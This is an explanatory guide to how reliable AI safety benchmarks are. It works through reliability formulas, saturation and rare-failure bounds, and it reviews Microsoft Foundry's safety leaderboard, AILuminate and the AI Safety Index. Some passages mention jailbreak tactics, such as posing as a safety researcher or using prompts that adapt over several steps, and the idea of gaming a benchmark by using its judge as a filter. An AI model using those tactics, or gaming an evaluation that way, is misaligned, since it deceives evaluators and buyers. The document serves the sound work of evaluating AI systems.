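A standard error describes one score or one gap. To judge a whole ranking, an evaluator also has to know how much the models really differ. Statistical reliability combines the two:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and σ (sigma) is the standard error of a typical score. It runs from 0, when all the differences are due to chance, to 1, when none are. With a standard error of 1.5 points, reliability is 0.80 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of three points, and 0.31 if they have a standard deviation of one.

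True scores are unknown, but an evaluator can estimate how much they vary by subtracting the chance variance from the variance of the measured scores. Suppose six models score 95%, 93%, 92%, 90%, 89% and 87% on 400 items. The variance of these scores is 8.4, and the average squared standard error is about 2.0, which leaves 6.4 for real differences. The reliability is 6.4 / 8.4, or 0.76. This estimate is rough because it uses only six models, and it is probably somewhat low if all six took the same items.

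Health researchers call the same quantity rankability when they compare hospitals. *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators* (Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues, 2019) defines σ² as the median squared standard error of the hospitals' results and reviews earlier findings. Van Dishoeck, Lingsma and colleagues examined seven indicators used in Dutch hospitals. Only one, unplanned repeat operations after bowel surgery, had a rankability above 0.7 (0.71). The other six ranged from 0 to 0.58. Rankability was much higher for pregnancy rates at large fertility clinics (0.90), while deaths after hip and knee replacement were almost useless for ranking (0.01).

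High reliability doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because the formula treats every lasting difference between models as real. If a judge consistently misreads one vendor's refusals, the error will create a gap that appears in every repeat of the test and may even raise reliability. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, a study of Dutch breast cancer care, accordingly describes differences beyond chance as only "potentially" due to quality of care.

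### Why a saturated test ranks badly

On a saturated test nearly every model scores close to 100%, so τ is small. The standard error shrinks too near 100%, but usually not by enough to compensate. The following hypothetical tests both have 400 items:

| | Saturated test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 98% | 70% |
| Standard deviation of true scores | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| Standard error | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
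| Reliability | 0.34 | 0.92 |

The harder test measures each model less precisely but ranks the models far better. Even a perfect judge and carefully worded instructions would not fix the saturated test, because an item that every model passes cannot distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The evaluator would need about 3,100 similar items to raise the saturated test's reliability to 0.8, and writing harder items would take less work. Several benchmarks in HELM Safety are also saturated.

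*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators check for saturation before choosing a benchmark, and warns that tests that are too hard are equally useless for comparison. A saturated test can still serve as a minimum requirement, since a model that scores 80% where others score 98% stands out.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A leaderboard of 80 old and new models may have a reliability of 0.9 because some of the old ones are much worse. If a buyer shortlists the top five, the true scores of those five may have a standard deviation of only one point, and the same test will rank them mostly by chance. The publisher's reliability figure for all 80 models therefore does not apply to the shortlist.

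### How much reliability a decision needs

Lingsma and colleagues suggested 0.7 as the threshold for high rankability, while the Dutch breast cancer study uses 0.75. In psychological testing, a common convention is 0.7 for research on groups and at least 0.9 for decisions about individuals. These are rules of thumb, and a buyer can learn more from the errors that each level implies. If true scores and chance errors both follow a normal distribution, the chance that a test ranks two randomly chosen models in the wrong order is arccos(√reliability) / π, with the angle in radians:

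| Reliability | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 7% |

A test that ranks 18% of model pairs in the wrong order may be good enough for cutting 30 models to ten, because most of the mistakes involve models of similar quality and the buyer will test the ten again. It is a poor basis for awarding a large contract when the top model leads only narrowly.

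The percentages are also the share of models that a test would put in the wrong half if a buyer split them at the midpoint into "safer" and "less safe." Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues examined this kind of error in *Physician Cost Profiling* (2010), using insurance claims from Massachusetts. Insurers were sorting doctors into tiers by cost and giving patients financial incentives to choose the cheaper ones. For 59% of the doctors, the cost score had a reliability below 0.7. The researchers estimated that a two-tier system would misclassify 22% of doctors.

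When a buyer sets a minimum score, the risk of wrongly accepting or excluding a model depends mainly on how close its true score is to that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 90% on a 400-item test. A model with a true score of 91% will fail roughly one time in five, while one with a true score of 93% will fail less than one time in a hundred. The buyer could retest models that score within two standard errors of the minimum before excluding or accepting them.

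Applying a minimum score also requires a more reliable test than ranking models does. An unusually hard batch of items lowers every model's score without changing the order much, but it can push several acceptable models below the minimum. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine of the agent benchmarks they examined in most detail.

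### Agents and their scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues studied how agents' scores vary with the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its text into actions. Question-and-answer tests don't have this source of variation. Some models do better with one scaffold than with another. They used nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. These benchmarks test abilities such as programming and web browsing, and the results may differ for safety.

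Rankings of specific combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold, had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. A buyer of a complete agent can use the first kind of ranking. An energy supplier that plans to put a model into its own software needs the second kind, and the leaderboard's top model may do worse in that software than a lower-ranked one.

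More tasks would barely help, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. In simplified form, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + T / number of tasks + S / number of scaffolds)

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, and S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds. If M is 9 and S is 6, a benchmark with two scaffolds can never exceed 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75, even with a million tasks. On the real benchmarks, the researchers estimated that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing test it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

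Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set cost more than $47,000 to run, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. This applies to buyers who want a model that is good at varied tasks, but a buyer with one narrow use still needs a test of that use.

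### Reliability of composite scores

Combining tests does not always produce a more reliable ranking. Austin and colleagues simulated 100 hospitals with three outcomes, modelled on death, readmission and a long stay, and combined the outcomes into a five-level scale. The combined measure had higher rankability than all three individual outcomes in only 22 of 48 scenarios. It achieved high rankability only when the correlation between outcomes was at least 0.5, and it never outperformed all three when the correlation was zero or negative.

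The same problem affects an average of refusal and over-refusal scores, since models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of three points in true scores and a standard error of 1.5 points in measured scores. If the true scores on the two tests have a correlation of −0.7, the models' strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out, and the reliability of the average falls to 0.55. It would be 0.80 with no correlation and 0.88 with a correlation of 0.9.

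A score that combines two conflicting behaviours needs more test items to rank models as well as a score for either one alone. Separate scores will often be more reliable and more useful.

### Places and bands

Ranks exaggerate small differences. Ten models with true scores spaced half a point apart span only 4.5 points, yet a league table gives them ten different places. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best model will come first only about 39% of the time. In the agent study by Hardy and colleagues, the order of many neighbouring models was close to random.

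Comparing many models also produces false alarms. Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences even if all ten models were equally good. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* does for its main results.

A publisher can show the uncertainty by giving each model a range of places. For a 400-item benchmark, it can draw 400 items at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models again on that sample. After doing this a thousand times, it reports the range that contains 95% of each model's places. A range such as "second to seventh" is less satisfying than "fourth", but it doesn't give buyers a false reason to prefer the fourth-place model to the fifth.

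Broad bands, such as "high", "middle" and "low", are safer than exact ranks because most chance changes in score don't move a model into another band. Near a boundary, though, a tiny difference can still put two similar models in different bands. A publisher also can't always define bands as groups of statistically indistinguishable models. If three models score 94%, 91.5% and 89% on separate sets of 400 items, the middle one does not differ significantly from either neighbour, but the first and third differ significantly from each other. Using fixed boundaries and publishing a margin of error for each score avoids implying that all models in a band are equal.

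### Failures too rare to count

When a model makes no mistakes on a test, the usual standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if the true failure rate is f. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately 3/n. After 400 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.75%, because a model with that failure rate would still pass all 400 about 5% of the time.

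For a serious harm, a failure rate of 0.75% may be far too high. If an energy supplier's agent has 20,000 conversations a month in which it could disclose a customer's data, finding no disclosures in a test of 400 such conversations cannot rule out 150 disclosures a month. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the supplier would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing between two models with failure rates of one and two in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 23,500 separate trials of each.

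The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test, and repeated runs of one conversation don't count as independent trials. The bound also assumes the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a fifth of them, like the transaction monitor in *Catching One in Five*, the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n, or 3.75% after 400 trials.

Evaluators can learn more from each trial by focusing on situations where failure is most likely, such as a caller who already knows the customer's address and date of birth. More failures make models easier to compare. But the supplier can't use the result to estimate monthly disclosures unless it knows how often such callers appear, so it still needs limits on what the agent can reveal.

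### Current practice in AI evaluation

Publishers of AI benchmarks seldom provide the information that these checks need. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that only 16% of the more than 440 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it mostly describes practice before Miller's proposals. He asked developers to publish the number of questions, the number of groups of related questions and the standard error beside every score, and to add paired differences when they compare models.

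NIST has since taken up the subject in two publications. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft of AI 800-2, which has three parts, including one on analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of agents. They use "reliability" differently, to mean how consistently one agent behaves, so a buyer who sees the word in a vendor's report should check which sense the vendor means.

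The second publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a single score can measure. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact items in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider range of similar items. A developer checking whether a new version still fails 300 known requests needs benchmark accuracy. A buyer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because customers' requests will differ from the test items.

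The same data can give different margins of error for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only a fixed set of items and so has no error from sampling them. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself while the evidence that they differ more generally remains weak. A vendor could truthfully report a significant lead on the benchmark that gives a buyer little evidence of how the models compare on new requests.

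AI 800-3 also recommends considering the generalized linear mixed model, a more elaborate method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. When NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three capability benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. It depends on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

Buyers can screen a published comparison without that method, because a score and the number of items are enough to calculate the simple standard error in a minute. When a lead is smaller than two standard errors of the gap, the buyer should ask for results on each item before giving the lead any weight. A larger lead still needs checking if many of the items are versions of the same request.

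## Three published safety scores checked against the conditions

Anyone choosing an AI model can already look up safety rankings and grades. Microsoft ranks models by how rarely they comply with harmful requests. The MLCommons benchmark AILuminate grades chatbots on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade the companies that develop the models.

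Validity depends on use, so each score is judged separately on whether it supports the use its publisher describes and whether it supports a purchasing decision. Some conditions can't be judged because the publisher hasn't released the evidence. The verdict for these is "not known", which leaves open whether the test is sound.

### Microsoft Foundry's safety leaderboard

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building software with AI models, had more than 1,900 models in its catalogue in June 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the leaderboard was likely to influence which models customers buy through Microsoft. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, told the Financial Times that the safety ranking would let people "directly shop and understand" what the models can do.

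In the launch post, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) promises a ranking of "the safest models" and calls it especially valuable in health care, education and financial services. Liu also introduces a chart of quality against safety that customers can use to pick the best-performing model that meets a minimum level of safety. These are all summative uses. The leaderboards are still in preview, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production workloads.

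The main ranking uses HarmBench, and five further leaderboards cover particular scenarios:

| Leaderboard | Test | Safer result | Microsoft's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | HarmBench | Lower attack success rate | Off |
| Harmful requests in context | HarmBench | Lower attack success rate | Off |
| Copyright violations | HarmBench | Lower attack success rate | Off |
| Detecting toxic text | ToxiGen | Higher F1 score | Off |
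| Knowledge of sensitive subjects | WMDP | Lower accuracy | On |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response. Despite the name, Microsoft sends the HarmBench requests directly, without any attack strategies. A model could therefore rank first and still produce harmful responses when a customer uses a jailbreak copied from the internet.

HarmBench covers seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. It does not cover self-harm, privacy or bias, and it does not test what an agent does with its tools or whether a model gives wrong answers to ordinary questions. These gaps matter most in the regulated fields that Liu singles out. A hospital, for example, would not learn from the score how a model responds to a suicidal patient. Liu acknowledges that HarmBench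 covers a limited set of topics and describes its value as a high-level view of safety trends.

The main score also combines refusal and copyright results, although HarmBench results reflect more than one attribute. Buyers can partly avoid this problem by checking the separate leaderboards for the three types of request. But Microsoft does not explain how it weights the three types in the main score, and the weights can determine how models rank.

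None of the leaderboards measures over-refusal. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would score badly on Microsoft's quality index because it would fail the reasoning and coding tests. A model that refused harmful requests and also harmless questions that sound dangerous would lose little on those tests, so it could do well on both axes of the quality–safety chart and still frustrate customers.

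For the ToxiGen leaderboard, Microsoft shows a model sentences that mention minority groups and scores how well it separates the hateful ones from the harmless ones. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful sentences that the model flags). A model that flags 90 of 100 hateful sentences and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.82. The score is useful to a company that wants a model to moderate comments, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how readily the model writes hateful text itself.

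WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that answers more questions correctly gets a worse result even if it would refuse to give users that information, so the score measures potential for harm more than behavior.

Turning Microsoft's filters off for HarmBench shows how each model behaves by itself. A buyer who keeps the filters on may see a different ranking if the filters catch more of one model's failures than another's. Leaving the filters on for WMDP probably makes little difference, because they target violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, not the subjects WMDP covers.

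HarmBench's automated judges score the responses. Microsoft gives no error rates for them, so a buyer cannot tell whether they misclassify some models' answers more often than others'. The requests are also public, which makes contamination more likely.

In other respects the selection of results is better than on a typical model card, because Microsoft runs the tests itself instead of copying developers' figures. But it tests only some text models and prioritizes Azure Direct Models, which it hosts and sells, so "the safest models" means the safest of those it chose to test.

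Microsoft bases its speed figures on 336 trials over 14 days, but it gives no margin of error or number of runs for safety. Suppose one model fails five of HarmBench's 100 contextual requests and another fails eight. A leaderboard would rank the first model higher, even though the 95% confidence interval for its three-point lead runs from about −4 to +10 points, treating the two results as independent.

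Microsoft warns that no single open benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that many benchmarks are saturated or poorly matched to the risk they are meant to measure, so scores may overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. It advises customers to evaluate models on their own data. The leaderboard can support Liu's claim about broad trends and help a buyer notice a model that answers plain requests for serious harm, but it can't identify the safest model for a hospital or a bank.

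### A competitor's criticism of the leaderboard

The most detailed public criticism is Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025), which appeared less than a month after the launch. It recommends Enkrypt AI's own leaderboard as a better solution. The company also sells safety filters and red-teaming.

Much of Enkrypt AI's criticism matches Microsoft's own description. Enkrypt AI is right that Microsoft uses only direct prompts, that ToxiGen measures detection, that the harmful-request categories leave out bias and self-harm, and that the scores come without confidence intervals. It is also right that an attack success rate counts a mild violation and detailed instructions for a weapon as equal failures.

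Enkrypt AI's other objections are less convincing. It lists regulated substances, weapons and criminal planning among the missing subjects, but HarmBench includes chemical and biological weapons, drugs and illegal activities. Coverage of firearms may be thin, but that is a weaker complaint. Enkrypt AI also objects that the different filter settings make results impossible to compare. That would be a serious problem if the filters blocked questions about biology or hacking, but Microsoft says they don't target those subjects. Its complaint about data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data, is about a risk that a test of ordinary requests is poorly suited to detect.

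Enkrypt AI doesn't mention over-refusal, although a buyer of a customer-service model would probably notice it sooner than most of the gaps it lists. It also doesn't say whether its own leaderboard reports the confidence intervals it wants from Microsoft. It concludes that a leaderboard is a starting point and should not be the sole basis for a decision, which is close to Microsoft's own advice.

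### AILuminate

MLCommons built AILuminate partly for purchasers. The *AILuminate* paper describes a single top-level grade that should help non-technical users answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" At the launch in December 2024, MLCommons said companies could use the results in their decisions immediately (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024).

The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

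- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- **Non-physical:** intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which are hazards in some applications and not in others

The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some come from a "naive" user who asks for something harmful outright, and others from a user who knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A separate set of 12,000 practice prompts comes from the same pool. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and gives developers the rest on request. This comes close to using shared definitions with separate items, which lets one benchmark serve both developers and buyers.

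A defined list of hazards with 1,000 prompts each gives much better coverage than most safety benchmarks. But the equal numbers also give every hazard the same weight in the overall grade, so defamation counts as much as child sexual exploitation. Buyers can use the grades for each hazard to apply their own priorities.

Some category names are broader than what the test measures. Under "specialised advice", a response about medicine, law or finance passes if it contains a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. A response that told a patient to take ten times the right dose would pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor. The *AILuminate* paper lists inaccurate medical advice among the hazards it leaves out, but a hospital that looked only at the grade for specialised advice could easily assume it was covered.

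The paper names other limits. Every test is a single prompt and response, so it misses harms that develop over a conversation. The prompts are artificial and follow American norms. The hazards do not include bias, and neither simulated user is an expert attacker. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, prompts that adapted to a model's responses went from 8% to 78% effective in fewer than five steps. A separate draft benchmark now tests jailbreaks, and MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test.

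#### How the grades work

The score is the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's written standard. MLCommons turns it into a grade mainly by comparing it with the score of a reference system:

| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
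| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. "Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download. The reference will probably improve over time, so an old grade can become too generous. The same system, with a violation rate of 1.6%, would be Very Good against a reference of 4% but only Fair against a reference of 1%.

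The judge is a group of language models, some of them trained for this task. MLCommons keeps its exact make-up secret because a developer could otherwise use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score. The judge is strict, so it raises many false alarms. The *AILuminate* paper argues that this affects grades much less than it might, because the reference system's score has the same bias.

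This argument is only partly right. False alarms that are equally common for every system still pull the ratios towards 1. Suppose the judge catches 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and the reference system's true violation rate is 3%:

| True violation rate | Correct ratio and grade | Rate the judge reports | Resulting ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33, Very Good | 3.9% | 0.68, Good |
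| 3% (reference) | 1.00, Good | 5.8% | 1.00, Good |
| 9% | 3.00, Poor | 11.3% | 1.96, Fair |

The systems are in the right order, but the best one is graded one level too low and the worst one level too high. The top grade, Excellent, allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses, so a system with no violations would miss it if the judge wrongly flagged even 0.2% of its responses.

If false alarms are more common for some systems than others, the ranking can be wrong too. MLCommons uses several judges partly to avoid favouring any one developer, and people check a sample of the judges' marks. But the paper gives no error rates for each system, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring them. MLCommons considered models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families for the judge, and these families also appear in the results.

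With 12,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds little uncertainty to the overall score. At a violation rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points. Grades for individual hazards are less certain. If a system has 12 violations in 1,000 responses and the reference has 20, the ratio is 0.6, or Good, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, which includes Very Good. The judge's errors add more uncertainty than the choice of prompts does, both overall and for individual hazards. According to the paper, the error band around a result can span several grades, and it widens as performance gets worse.

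AILuminate's grade counts only violations, so it doesn't measure over-refusal either. MLCommons discourages developers from training a system to refuse the tested topics and may exclude those that do, but buyers still can't tell from the grade how often a system refuses harmless requests. A low violation rate can also come from incompetence. In a pilot test with images, some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. The paper doesn't report whether results on the 12 hazards reflect one attribute or several. This matters less if buyers treat the overall grade as a summary of separate behaviours, which is the sensible reading.

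#### Who appears in the results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems. None was rated Excellent. Four were Very Good (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE), and eight were Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two were Fair, and OLMo, an older model included as a control, was Poor. The list includes both bare models and complete systems, and the grade can depend on which is tested. Mistral Large was Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output.

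All 15 are now old. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark as current. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked across the AILuminate family, but the draft jailbreak results don't identify the models, so buyers can't use them to choose one.

Developers can also keep their systems out of the published results. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems that met the requirements but were left out because their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan TurboS from Tencent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Naming them is good practice because buyers can at least see who declined. For the first release, companies that sponsored the project could choose to have a system included. MLCommons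 has since announced a policy defining which systems it will test.

According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take an unpublished online practice test that uses the same secret judge and about half of the full prompt set. They could use it to pick the best of several variants before the official test. A checklist in the *AILuminate* paper also says MLCommons had not adopted a strict limit on evaluations per developer. MLCommons' rules do address well the risk that a developer tests one version and sells another. A developer that advertises a result must sell the system with the same weights, system prompt and safety features as in the test, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban.

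The working group behind the benchmark includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems the benchmark grades. They bring expertise that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in what counts as a violation.

Of the three scores, AILuminate comes closest to supporting the use its publisher claims. A Poor grade is a good reason to look for another chatbot, but a Good grade is weaker evidence. MLCommons warns that doing well doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. The grade alone isn't enough to decide whether to buy a system, particularly when the system on offer is newer than the results.

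### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute presents it as an independent assessment of how responsibly leading companies develop and deploy AI, in a form that specialists and the general public can use. The institute does not claim that the index ranks products.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
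|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, major incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling far more capable systems |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
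| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing system prompts, reporting incidents |

The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, mainly from companies' publications, research, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts in AI research and governance then read the evidence for the domains that matched their expertise and graded each company in those domains from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

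| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The index covers company conduct broadly, including things no benchmark can measure, such as whether employees can safely report a danger. It measures much less of how a product responds. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks of model behaviour, and they would make up about 7% of the overall score if an expert weighted the nine indicators of current harms equally. One of the four is HELM Safety, and most of its tests of harmful requests are now passed by nearly every model.

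Weighting all domains equally puts Meta fourth overall, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it gets a D− on current harms and they both get a C−. Meta ranks higher because of the other domains, mainly its published safety framework, risk assessment and governance. A regulator interested in how companies manage risk may find this order reasonable, but a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils would care more about current harms, where reviewers mentioned Meta's record on children's safety.

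#### Silence and bad practice

Companies control most of the evidence, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that does careful work in private may therefore get a lower grade than one that describes mediocre work at length.

A company's grade can depend partly on whether it answered the survey, because its answers supply evidence that can raise the grade and responding is itself one of the 37 indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they hold the top five places. The four companies that did not answer hold the bottom four. For the first time, xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. However, responsible companies may be more willing to answer, and reviewers had other reasons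 to mark xAI down, including reports that people used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

The institute chose companies more systematically, considering Arena's ranking on April 11, 2026, continued investment in leading models and regional balance. A company also can't avoid a grade by staying silent, which is an advantage over AILuminate. But the index covers only nine companies, so buyers considering another supplier will find no grade. The selection date is also a limitation. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index although it had no model among the ten most capable at the time, and DeepSeek released its V4 model after that date.

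#### Agreement among the graders

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages, so readers can't calculate how far the experts agreed. An average of C could come from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs. The published comments show at least one difference, on whistleblowing. Some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

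Reviewers may also have applied some indicators unevenly. The index describes military work by most of the nine companies, but notes that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon they criticised. They may have considered it for other companies without saying so. Reviewers also knew which company they were grading, which is hard to avoid when the evidence consists of that company's own policies. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and provided information on Chinese regulation to help them judge Chinese companies fairly. It acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them set their own weights makes grades less consistent.

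Small differences in the table deserve little trust. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.3 / 5 / 6 = 0.01, which is the entire gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The letter grades also depend on how scores are rounded. The institute's results table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, while the text beside it lists a C+, which starts at 2.3. The table's letters are consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise Anthropic from C+ to B− and xAI and DeepSeek to D−, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F.

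Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. The institute has added two indicators and one expert since the previous edition, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct stayed the same.

Companies can supply evidence through the survey, but the institute's published method doesn't include a stage at which they can see a draft grade, object and receive a reply. Such a stage would help catch factual errors, which averaging the experts' grades can't remove because all the experts in a domain read the same evidence. However, companies with large policy teams could also use it to argue their grades up.

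The index supports broad comparisons, which is its stated purpose. The top three companies score above 2 and the bottom five below 0.9. A few changed grades could not explain a gap that wide, although differences in disclosure probably explain part of it. The index can also help a buyer examine a supplier, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly describes it as more useful for judging vendors' governance than for ranking products. The evidence behind each grade is more useful to a buyer than the grade itself. For example, it shows that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad internal use.

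### The three scores side by side

The verdicts below assume the reader is choosing a product. The index would do better on content validity if the reader were deciding which companies to watch or press for change.

| Condition | Foundry safety leaderboard | AILuminate | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | **Not met.** Seven subjects and direct requests only; nothing on self-harm, privacy, bias or agents' actions | **Partly met.** Twelve defined hazards with 1,000 prompts each, but single exchanges only and no check that advice is correct | **Not met.** Broad coverage of company conduct, but only four of 37 indicators test how models respond |
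| Construct validity | **Partly met.** Separate results for three types of request, but the main score mixes them and over-refusal goes unmeasured | **Not known.** Clear definition of a violation, but no analysis of what drives the scores and no measure of over-refusal | **Not met.** Poor disclosure lowers a grade in the same way as poor practice |
| Freedom from selection bias | **Partly met.** Microsoft runs the tests itself, but gives priority to models it sells | **Partly met.** Strict rules on the version sold, but developers can opt out and practise privately | **Partly met.** Companies can't opt out, but four of the nine supplied no survey evidence |
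| Freedom from measurement bias | **Not known.** No error rates for the judges; public items; filters off | **Not met.** False alarms pull grades towards "Good", and error rates for each system are unpublished | **Not known.** Experts know whom they are grading, and their individual grades are confidential |
| Statistical reliability | **Not known.** No margins of error or number of runs | **Partly met.** Many prompts, but the judge's errors can spread a result over several grades | **Not known.** No published agreement among experts; some places depend on 0.01 points |

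## Deciding with scores that meet only some of the conditions

None of the three published scores meets all five conditions, but a hospital or ministry still has to choose a model. People who agree about these scores' faults can disagree about whether anyone should publish them.

### Whether to publish an imperfect score

Supporters of publication argue that a public ranking gives developers a reason to improve, and that buyers without scores will rely on marketing. Opponents reply that a misleading score is worse than none, because buyers who trust it may skip tests they would otherwise have run, and vendors can keep quoting it long after the publisher has corrected or abandoned it.

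Health care had a similar argument. In 2012, a National Quality Forum task force considered whether every measure the Forum endorsed should appear on a public website. It recorded concerns that patients would have very little information for choosing a provider without such a rule, but also that too much public reporting would overwhelm them.

Whether a flawed score is better than none depends on the flaw. A test that ranks 18% of model pairs in the wrong order still helps a buyer who would otherwise pick at random and be wrong half the time. But if a judge consistently misreads one vendor's refusals, the worse model may come first every time, and picking at random would be better. The case for publishing a score is therefore strong if it is only imprecise and the publisher states the margin of error, but weak if it may favour some vendors by an unknown amount.

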